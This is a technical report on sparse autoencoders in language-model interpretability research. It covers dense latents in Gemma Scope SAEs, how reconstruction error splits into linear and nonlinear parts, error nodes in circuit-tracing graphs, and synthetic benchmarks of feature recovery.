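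The reason is that a latent can't be negative. Suppose some quantity in the activations follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single latent could represent it if the decoder bias were set to a very low value, such as −3, and the latent added the difference back on each token. Latent D in the worked example does something similar. The latent's average value would be about 3, and with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 it would fire on 99 per cent of tokens. Two latents could instead represent the quantity, one for values above the mean and one for values below it. Their combined average value would be 0.8, and with the same threshold each would fire on 31 per cent of tokens. On the other 38 per cent, both would be off because the quantity is close to its mean. The pair is sparser by either measure, but it uses one more latent in the dictionary.

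Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the best solution exactly for data that vary along a single line. The solution has one latent if the quantity that varies is sparse and two opposite ones if it is dense, and neither latent of a pair fires on more than half of the data. If the penalty is small, the SAE can reconstruct the quantity almost perfectly wherever the bias lies, so the bias moves to the point that minimizes the sum of the latents' values. This point is the median, so at most half of the data lie on either side. For a quantity that is zero on most tokens and positive on the rest, the median is zero and nothing lies below it, so a second latent would never fire. The pairs also disappear if latents may take negative values.

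Dorrell's analysis assumes an ideal encoder and a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, whereas the SAEs in Sun and colleagues' study limit the number of active latents. The bell-curve example suggests that the same reasoning applies to both. Dorrell's analysis also implies that perfect optimisation would produce opposite pairs of latents, which casts doubt on an earlier interpretation by Gao and colleagues. They noticed such pairs among the densest latents of their GPT-2 SAEs and took them for a failure of optimisation.

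A pair of dense latents is therefore best understood as the positive and negative sides of one quantity. Counting latents can make the number of dense quantities look twice as large as it is. A pair also doesn't show that the model has two opposing concepts, since the split arises because latents can't be negative.

### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

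| Class | Test | Cut-off | Where found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the text throughout |
| Context-binding | Share of steering effects in the expected direction | above 75% | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction in ten directions that barely affect the output | above 0.2 | Last layers |
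| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens with the same first letter | at least 90% | Dense only in the last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Accuracy of predicting firing from the part of speech | above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Early layers |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | above 0.75 | One pair per layer, in most layers |

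For the position class, the researchers measured how far each activation extends along a latent's decoder direction, rather than the latent's own value, over 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. The correlation therefore describes the direction and doesn't depend on the SAE's threshold. One paragraph latent did not respond when they inserted extra line breaks for formatting, which suggests that it tracks real paragraph boundaries.

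The meaningful-word latents are the least precise class. Their firing is hard to predict from a single part of speech, but easier to predict from a broad group of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Prediction from this group scores about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. A latent would reach that score if, for example, 80 per cent of the tokens it fires on belonged to the group and 80 per cent of the tokens it does not fire on fell outside it.

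#### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

A context-binding latent fires on long stretches of text about one subject, but the subject changes from passage to passage. In one passage, one latent of a layer 12 pair fired on facts about a casino, and the other fired on the search for a buyer. In another passage, one of the two fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues had it continue a passage with and without steering. To steer it, they removed the activation's component along the pair and added one latent's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the passage. Another language model judged which latent's earlier text the continuation resembled more. For several pairs, when steering changed the verdict, the change was in the expected direction more than 75 per cent of the time,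 compared with about half the time by chance.

The judge also compared continuations with text from other passages on which the same latents had fired. For the eleven pairs with the best results, it found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage and 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other passages. This fits the idea that the latents mark whichever subject is current, much as what "the former" refers to depends on the text. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents have a constant but very abstract meaning. Either way, the standard method of collecting a latent's strongest examples from many texts would make these latents look meaningless, even though they affect the model's output.

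#### Latents that control confidence

The nullspace latents provide the clearest evidence that a dense direction does something in the model. At its last step, the model multiplies the activation vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each possible next token. Some directions barely affect these scores, and they make up the matrix's approximate nullspace. Only 0.4 per cent of the latents at layer 25 have more than a fifth of their encoder direction in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three quarters of those latents are dense, and these dense ones make up 40 per cent of all dense latents in the layer.

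A direction in the matrix's nullspace has no direct effect on the scores, but it can still affect the prediction because the model first rescales the vector to a standard length. Suppose the part of the vector that determines the scores has length 3 and the part in the nullspace has length 4. The total length is 5, so after rescaling, the first part has 3/5 of the standard length. Without the nullspace part, it would have the full standard length, so the scores would be further apart and the model would be more confident.

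Sun and colleagues tested each latent by removing the information along its direction. Removing one pair of nullspace latents made the model's predictions more confident, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed. The pair's activation also correlated strongly with the model's uncertainty from token to token. Removing other nullspace latents had almost no effect, so classifying a latent as nullspace doesn't explain its function.

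#### First letters and the principal component

Alphabet latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with the same letter. One fires on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 or 99 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "t". Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents at layer 25, of which 21 are dense. These 21 make up about a fifth of all dense latents in that layer. Other alphabet latents respond to longer beginnings such as "br" and fire on only 0.6 per cent of tokens. The dense and sparse versions do much the same job, so the 10 per cent threshold does not mark a natural division between latents. Whether an SAE represents initial letters with one dense latent or several sparse ones may depend partly on the size of its dictionary.

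Before this classification, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, had reported that dense latents align with the directions along which activations vary most. Sun and colleagues found only partial support for the explanation this suggests, that dense latents are just an easy way to reduce the reconstruction error. One pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, but the other dense latents have little in common with even the top five components. Changing the SAE's L0 or dictionary size did not remove the pair or produce many more like it.

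In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a similar latent in an SAE of a different design. It fires on 20 per cent of tokens and has no visible meaning. Researchers often treat one latent as a special case of another if it fires only when the other does, as a latent for "spaniel" might fire only when one for "dog" does. By this criterion, many specific latents were special cases of the dense one. But when Cao and colleagues examined the ten that fitted the criterion best, the dense latent's direction had very little similarity to any of their concepts. If a latent fires together with a dense one, that is therefore weak evidence that the two are related in meaning.

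#### How much the classes explain

The dense latents change with depth. Sun and colleagues compared the dense subspaces of different layers and found that layers 0 to 4 largely share one and layers 10 to 22 share another. The last few layers have a third subspace, and the number of dense latents rises in the final two. The retraining experiment used the last layer, where latents related to the output are common, so its result may not hold as well in the middle layers.

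The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The researchers chose the cut-offs by judgement, and some latents pass more than one test. They point out that a latent may fail every test because it mixes two real quantities, as in the sum-and-difference example. Most of the classification comes from one model, with one dictionary size and one L0 per layer.

Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic independently found similar results in a different model. They examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents and found plausible interpretations for six. These included latents for commas, line breaks and words that carry content, and one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end. Chen and Batson were surprised that such latents exist in a dictionary of this size, which had ample room to split them into more specific ones. They suspect that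 the other four also have a role, but ten informally interpreted latents are too little evidence to be sure.

The transcoder's dense latents did not form opposite pairs. Even the two whose meanings were closest to complementary, for places where a sentence can and can't end, had a similarity of only −0.14. This fits the explanation that a pair in an SAE reconstructs the two sides of one quantity. A transcoder's latents instead describe what a layer does with its input, and these operations need not have opposites.

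### How L0 affects dense latents

Some latents are dense because of the SAE's settings. In an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512, for example, the average latent fires on 512/2,048, or 25 per cent, of inputs whatever the model represents, so it is dense by definition. Gao and colleagues trained such an SAE on GPT-2 and describe many of its latents as extremely dense. They compare such solutions to principal components, which describe the data efficiently but need not correspond to separate concepts.

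Gao and colleagues also switched off latents one at a time and measured how widely the effect spread over the scores for the next 16 tokens. At moderate k, larger values gave latents with more concentrated effects, but at k = 512 the trend reversed. GPT-2's activations have only 768 dimensions, so training an SAE that can use 512 latents at once does little to favour sparse ones. This can't explain the dense latents in Gemma. With 16,384 latents, even an L0 of 200 gives an average density of 1.2 per cent, so a latent that fires on 30 per cent of tokens is an exception.

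Too low an L0 causes a different problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that an SAE with too few active latents can reduce its error by mixing features together. In their simplest example, one feature is present alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both features are present on another 40 per cent, and neither on the rest. Each has a strength of 1, and only one latent may fire. If that latent represents the first feature correctly, it misses the second whenever both are present:

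0.4 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4

A latent that points between the two features, in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, is slightly wrong about both cases but has a much lower average error:

0.4 · 0.308 + 0.4 · 0.077 ≈ 0.154

Training therefore favours the mixture. In a larger simulation with 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE restricted to an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct features and the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would mean rejecting the one with the correct features.

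The damage was worst for the latents that tracked the most frequent features. One likely reason is that a frequent feature is present on many tokens where its own latent is not selected, and the latents that do fire can reduce the reconstruction error by including a little of it. A dense signal may then spread over many latents that look sparse, while its own latent picks up parts of other features. The simulated SAEs also mixed features when L0 was too high, but many latents were still correct.

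On Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with an L0 of around 200 were best at detecting known concepts with a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. At an L0 of 750, one Gemma SAE showed signs that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others, which is plausible if one L0 has to suit both rare and frequent features. They did not examine dense latents in these language models separately. Still, their results give reason to expect that some uninterpretable dense latents are distorted versions of real signals, and that a better choice of L0 would make them clearer. Repeating Sun and colleagues' classification at several values of L0 would test this.

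### Penalties against frequent firing

Researchers can also train SAEs that have almost no dense latents. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind described a small change to the penalty of JumpReLU SAEs. If pᵢ is the density of latent i, the standard penalty is proportional to the sum of all pᵢ. The new one is proportional to

Σ ( pᵢ + pᵢ² / p₀ )

where p₀ sets the density at which the squared term becomes important. Under the standard penalty, one latent that fires on 40 per cent of tokens costs as much as forty that fire on 1 per cent each, namely 0.4. With p₀ = 0.1, the single latent costs 2.0 and the forty together only 0.44.

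The SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most latents that fired on more than 10 per cent of inputs and left the rest of the frequency distribution nearly unchanged. It slightly increased reconstruction error at the same L0, but the SAEs still compared well with TopK SAEs.

Smith and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model explain each latent and then use the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. The average score over all latents showed no clear benefit from the new penalty. They argue that this average is misleading because it gives a latent that fires constantly the same weight as one that hardly ever fires. In an extreme case, thousands of latents could each detect a particular pair of tokens and score perfectly, while a few incomprehensible dense latents did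 nearly all the reconstruction. When they weighted the scores by density, the new penalty tended to do better than the standard one. They did not test the SAEs on practical tasks such as steering.

A higher score does not prove that the penalty has made the SAE more faithful to the model. An SAE can lower the penalty by splitting a dense latent into four, each of which fires on a different quarter of its tokens. With p₀ = 0.1, this reduces the penalty for a latent with a density of 40 per cent from 2.0 to 0.8, although the four together represent nothing new. Smith and colleagues mention this possibility. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their post on the penalty, a reader made the related objection that if the dense latents span a real dense subspace, splitting them could move the SAE further from the model's features even as its scores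 improve. The researchers replied that this was quite plausible and that they were offering the penalty as an idea to build on.

Sun and colleagues' results strengthen the objection, at least for position and confidence, which are useful for the model to represent on every token. One could test the objection by comparing the subspace of the dense latents in a standard SAE with the directions that the penalised SAE learns. If the penalised SAE's sparser latents cover the same subspace without having clearer meanings, the penalty has only divided the dense signal among more latents. If they no longer cover it, the missing part has probably gone into the reconstruction error.

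## Measurements of the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error can have at least four sources. The dictionary may lack latents for some features, including the very rare ones that Olah expects to exist. The activations may contain structure that a few active latents can't express, such as a signal spread thinly over many dimensions or a quantity that the model represents along a curve. Part of the activation may be noise. The SAE also makes errors, such as activating a latent too weakly or on the wrong token.

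Engels and colleagues combine these sources in a model of activations, which they offer as a hypothesis:

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x)

Here yᵢ is the direction of feature i and wᵢ is its strength on the token. Dense(x) is everything else, meaning noise and any structure that doesn't fit into a small number of directions. Suppose that the SAE has learned the m most common features and that its imperfect version of each one is ŵᵢŷᵢ. Subtracting the reconstruction from x leaves

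error = Σ₍ᵢ﹥ₘ₎ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x) + Σ₍ᵢ≤ₘ₎ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ)

The first term contains the missing features, and the last is called introduced error. A larger dictionary directly reduces only the first term, so whether larger SAEs can eventually explain a model depends on how big the other two are. Nobody can observe the three terms separately, so researchers have looked for indirect ways to tell them apart.

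### Predicting the error from the activation

One way to study the reconstruction error is to test how much of it a single linear map, applied to every token, can predict from the activation. A feature the SAE has not learned contributes the same vector to the error as to the activation. If that vector is nearly perpendicular to the directions the SAE has learned, a linear map can extract it from the activation. Errors caused by a latent's threshold should be harder for a linear map to predict, because a threshold is not linear.

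Engels and colleagues did this for 329 public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. They fitted each linear map on the activations at 150,000 of the remaining tokens and tested it on the other 97,000 or so.

They first predicted only the size of the error, measured as its squared length. The prediction typically explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance, although it was worse in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors (the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's own loss) did not work as well, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

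Predicting the whole error vector is harder, because the map must also get the error's direction right. The explained share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent, depending on the SAE, and was lower for larger dictionaries and for higher L0. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, but the map does more than correct for this shrinkage. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5, whereas it would be near 1 if the map only corrected for shrinkage.

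The part of the error that the map predicts is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. If B is the fitted matrix,

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activations' variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.25 and the linear map predicts half of the error's variance, the nonlinear FVU is 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.125.

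In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if L0 was held fixed. The invented numbers below illustrate this pattern.

| Dictionary | FVU | Share of error that is linear | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 37.5% | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Large | 0.15 | 17% | 0.025 | 0.125 |

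All of the improvement comes from the linear part. On the hypothesis above, this is because extra latents capture missing features, which are mostly in the linear part, while introduced error stays about the same. That seems reasonable, since a larger SAE still uses the same number of latents for each token, and each active latent adds its own error. Raising L0 did lower the nonlinear FVU. In other layers, the nonlinear FVU also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but that trend is uncertain because few SAEs were available there.

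Small and large SAEs also reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicts a larger SAE's error on that token well, so researchers can estimate where a large SAE will do badly before training it.

### Linear error and missing features are different things

The linear error does not reliably measure how many features are still missing, because it can also come from a latent that reconstructs its direction too weakly. In the worked example from the beginning of the report, latent D fires on every token but reconstructs exactly half of the second coordinate, x₂, so the error in that coordinate is always x₂/2. A linear map predicts this error perfectly, even though no feature is missing.

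Latents A and B respond only when the first coordinate, x₁, is above 1 or below −1, and then they reconstruct it with a value whose magnitude is too small by 1. The error is 1 for every x₁ above 1, −1 for every x₁ below −1, and x₁ itself in between. This introduced error is not linear in x₁, but if x₁ is spread evenly between −5 and 5, the best straight line still predicts about 84 per cent of the error's variance. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates introduced error when it can be predicted linearly. The method can also overestimate it, because a matrix can't cleanly separate a missing feature from learned features that overlap with it.

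They tested the method on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions. They knew the components of these vectors and could add noise to imitate either dense structure or introduced error. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error. The method failed the same test on sums of random vectors. Removing more of the components should have left the nonlinear part unchanged, but it rose and fell even without noise. The split is therefore reliable only if the missing features resemble those that SAEs have already found.

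Engels and colleagues also looked for differences between the linear and nonlinear errors. They chose an SAE for Gemma 2 9B in which the two were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each. The FVU was 0.54 for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error. When a language model used written explanations of the latents to predict where they fire, its accuracy was about five percentage points higher for latents learned from the linear error. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Since both new SAEs explained less than half of the variance, the linear error does not seem to consist only of ordinary features that more latents would capture.

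If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each with a fixed strength, its squared length is the sum of the squared strengths of the features present, which a linear formula can calculate exactly. Linear formulas predicted the squared length of the original activations almost perfectly. They predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error notably less well than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features of this kind.

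### Irreducible loss

Gao and colleagues had already found signs that some error would survive in SAEs of any size. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the reconstruction error. With n latents, of which k are active, it is

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first exponential shrinks as n grows, while the second is the irreducible loss, which does not depend on n. For k = 128, the formula gives the following values.

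| Latents | Part that shrinks | Irreducible loss | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 1.05 million | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
| 16.8 million | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger removes less than a third of the error, and most of the error remaining at the largest size is irreducible. The irreducible error is slightly higher for sparser SAEs, at about 0.20 for k = 32. The formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

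The floor is extrapolated from SAEs of finite size, and a different formula could put it elsewhere, but including it made the fits much better. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, and that in the extreme case, unstructured noise would produce a floor like this.

For Gemma 2 9B, the total error seems to have a floor above the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues infer that some linear error would remain even in extremely large SAEs. If so, SAEs may fail to learn some directions, however many latents they have. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a separate dense channel for such directions, which would be an alternative to representing them with dense latents.

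### How much the error costs the model

If the error were only noise, removing it would make the model's predictions only slightly worse. Researchers can test this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs, which removes the error, and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token.

The answer depends greatly on how they report it. A common measure is the share of loss recovered:

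loss recovered = (loss with activation set to zero − loss with SAE) / (loss with activation set to zero − normal loss)

Gao and colleagues report that their SAE with 16 million latents recovers 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss by this measure. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute.

Both figures describe the same increase in loss. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss enormously, so the percentage has a very large denominator. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal loss is 2.0 and the loss with a zeroed activation is 12.0. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.18 then recovers 9.82/10, or 98.2 per cent. But a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so an extra 0.18 can cancel the gain from a large part of the training. The comparison with compute is more informative about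 how much of the model's ability the latents explain, but it covers only average performance and doesn't identify which abilities the model lost.

To find which part of the error reduces the model's performance, Engels and colleagues inserted the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error into Gemma 2 9B. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have restored slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore can't be mostly noise that the model ignores.

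#### The dispute over harmful errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors harm a model more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations of GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, and with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. SAEs seemed to make systematic errors where the model was most sensitive. If so, lowering the reconstruction error might not make an SAE more faithful.

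However, the random errors may have been an unfairly weak baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random error spreads evenly over all of them. If 77 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions carried nearly all the variation, only a tenth of a random error's squared length would lie in those dimensions, and the rest might have little effect on the model.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had tried a more realistic comparison in a separate 2024 study of GPT-2. They moved an activation towards another one, either real or randomly generated with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They did not test SAE errors, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later identified a flaw in their method. Moving an activation x towards a target t adds a multiple of t − x, which partly erases x. Much of the effect may come from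 this erasure, so the comparison is not a fair one for errors that don't erase anything. Heimersheim has since said that the flaw made him less confident in part of the earlier results.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment on about two million tokens and confirmed that reconstructions did more harm than evenly spread random errors. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction of the error, most of the gap closed. At layer 6, the reconstructions and these new errors had almost the same effect, but at other layers there were differences they could not explain. Engels and colleagues summarize this work as showing that the effect disappears, which is slightly too strong.

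SAE errors thus seem to be about as harmful as other errors that resemble real variation in the activations. The damage is no smaller for this similarity, but there is no longer a reason to think that SAEs are unusually damaging. If anything, the similarity suggests that the error lies in directions the model uses.

Real activations in GPT-2 seem to sit on plateaus, where small random changes barely affect later layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations made by adding up SAE latents do not have such plateaus, even though they resemble real activations in another test of sensitivity. This suggests that SAE reconstructions lack them too.

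### Error nodes in circuit studies

The error matters most to researchers who trace how a model arrives at an answer step by step. They can't leave it out, because the model would behave differently. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the SAE error as part of the computation. In its diagrams of the small model Pythia-70M, some nodes are latents and others are error nodes, each containing the whole error vector of one SAE at one token. The errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

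Researchers studied how a language model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the teacher is" and "the teachers are". They estimated how much the model's preference between the two verb forms would change if each node had the value it takes in the other sentence, and kept the nodes with the largest effects. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 of its neurons reproduced only half.

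That comparison makes the latents look better than they are, because a single error node can carry as much information as a whole layer. Marks and colleagues therefore also measured performance without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention and MLP layers did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which uses a different method to find important nodes, reports the same pattern. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, so an error there affects all of them.

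Marks and colleagues could also eliminate the model's performance by removing just a few latents and leaving every error node in place. For this task, the model therefore needed the information in both the latents and the errors.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) includes error nodes in its attribution graphs, which trace a model's response to a single prompt. The graphs use cross-layer transcoders, so the error is the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to predict. With the largest transcoders, the normalized error was about 11.5 per cent for a small 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the transcoder replaced the small model's MLPs entirely, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases, in which the model was more than 80 per cent confident.

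Researchers studying a single prompt can add the errors back as fixed values, which makes the output match the original model exactly. Because this match is guaranteed, it can't be used to judge how good the explanation is. An error node can influence later nodes but has no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the gap with two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from known sources rather than errors. The replacement score counts only influence traceable all the way back to the prompt. They report both scores on one example prompt for their cross-layer transcoder and for ordinary transcoders trained separately on each layer.

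| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score | Average path length on another prompt | Completeness to the power of path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.40 |

The last column is a rough calculation to explain why the replacement scores are so much lower. If errors supply a fifth of the input at each step, 80 per cent of the influence remains one step back and 64 per cent remains two steps back. The close agreement is partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt. But the calculation shows how modest errors at each step can hide a large part of a long computation.

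On unusual text, reconstruction errors can hide nearly all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for malware in scrambled spelling, which the model refuses. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph contains the latents for refusal but doesn't show what activated them. An average score over ordinary text would not reveal this problem, and unusual prompts are often the ones safety researchers want to understand.

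### Attempts to reduce the error

Some of the error could come from a poor choice of latents rather than a poor dictionary. An SAE's encoder selects latents in a single step, whereas a slower search can add them one by one and adjust their values each time. Engels and colleagues applied such a search to the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, keeping the dictionaries and L0 unchanged. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. Engels and colleagues suspect that the search mainly corrects easy mistakes such as shrinkage.

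Information from earlier in the model was more useful. Other SAEs' reconstructions of the inputs to the residual stream at layer 20 (the previous layer's stream and the attention and MLP outputs) predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error there and 6 to 10 per cent of the total error. This could let researchers trace some of the error that circuit diagrams now leave unexplained, though most of it would remain.

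Training an SAE on specialized text mainly reduces the linear error. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the split into linear and nonlinear error for SAEs they had trained on medical text, and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This fits the idea that missing features contribute mostly to the linear error, since a medical SAE should have latents for more medical concepts. It also means that specialization alone probably won't remove the remaining error.

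### Accurate reconstructions with misleading latents

A small error does not guarantee that the latents correspond to the model's own concepts. Some of the strongest evidence comes from concepts that vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, temperatures, years and colours along curves or curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. These shapes affect what the model writes. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

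Suppose that the hue of a colour lies on a circle. An SAE can represent this circle in two ways. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two of them active. Or each latent can cover one stretch of the circle, with only one active at a time. This leaves about 5 per cent of the variance unexplained with eight latents, and about 1.3 per cent with sixteen. Sparsity favours the second solution, which splits one continuous quantity into separate detectors and adds a small error for hues that fall between them.

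Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and analysed only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each manifold, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving well after the group had as many latents as the manifold's dimensions required. The SAEs had mixed the two solutions, spreading each concept over many partly redundant latents. In the case of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

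In these cases most of the structure was in the reconstruction rather than the error, but it was not recognizable from any single latent. Bhalla and colleagues partly recovered it by grouping latents that tend to fire together or to exclude each other. This method found the known groups for temperature and colour, and a new one that seems to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They regard the method as a workaround, because latents that contribute to several concepts blur the groups.

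Even a perfect reconstruction leaves the choice of latents open. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that vary along a single direction v. The proof uses two latents whose directions lean away from v on opposite sides, at an angle θ:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

where u is perpendicular to v. When both latents have the value a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly a · v. Another pair handles negative values of a. Any angle between 0 and 90 degrees works, so infinitely many SAEs have zero error, and two of them can have directions that are almost perpendicular to each other.

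If two latents point 80 degrees away from an activation of length 1, on opposite sides of it, reconstructing the activation takes a value of about 2.9 for each latent. Switching off one of them leaves an error of length 2.9, larger than the error of length 1 left by switching off both. A researcher who tested only one of the latents would conclude that it was very important to the model, although its direction is nearly perpendicular to the activation.

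In practice, SAEs with similar reconstruction errors can learn different dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes training runs with limited compute in which the reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the decoder directions of SAEs with different random starting points agreed barely more than expected by chance.

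## Tests of what sparse autoencoders miss or misreport

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents directly against one. On artificial data, however, they choose the features themselves, and in a model of a board game they know the position the model has to track. They can also train an SAE on a network with random weights to see how good the results look when the network has learned nothing.

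### Artificial data with known features

The data in *SynthSAEBench* imitate a language model's activations. Each activation is a sum of feature directions, on average 34 of them, drawn from a set of 16,384 in a 768-dimensional space. The most common feature is present in 40 per cent of samples and the rarest in about 1 in 2,000. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if a general one such as "dog" is. Every feature is a fixed direction, as SAEs assume, so in that respect the test is easier than one on a real model.

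The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models are probably also much smaller than the number of features. Even a perfect SAE of this size could have a separate latent for only a quarter of the features. The benchmark therefore measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

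F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the latents did not fully extract. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision. The SAEs with the best reconstruction, which select their latents one at a time, were poor at detecting features.

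At an L0 of 15, less than half the true value, the number of dead latents rose in two of the SAE designs. Some of these "dead" latents still fire occasionally, as mentioned earlier. The dead latents can't be accurate detectors of rare features, because even the rarest feature should appear about 500 times in the million samples used for the count. A modified auxiliary loss reduced their number, and two other designs had no such problem on the same data, so these latents were dead because of how the SAEs were trained.

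Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of features SAEs recover when they have as many latents as there are features. They built 100-dimensional activations, each containing an average of 20 out of 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered if a latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, recovered 3 of the 3,200, yet it explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

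In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, while the explained variance was about 71 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features produce about 55 per cent of all firings, and the most common 43 per cent produce about 99 per cent. An SAE can therefore miss more than half of the features and still cover nearly all firings.

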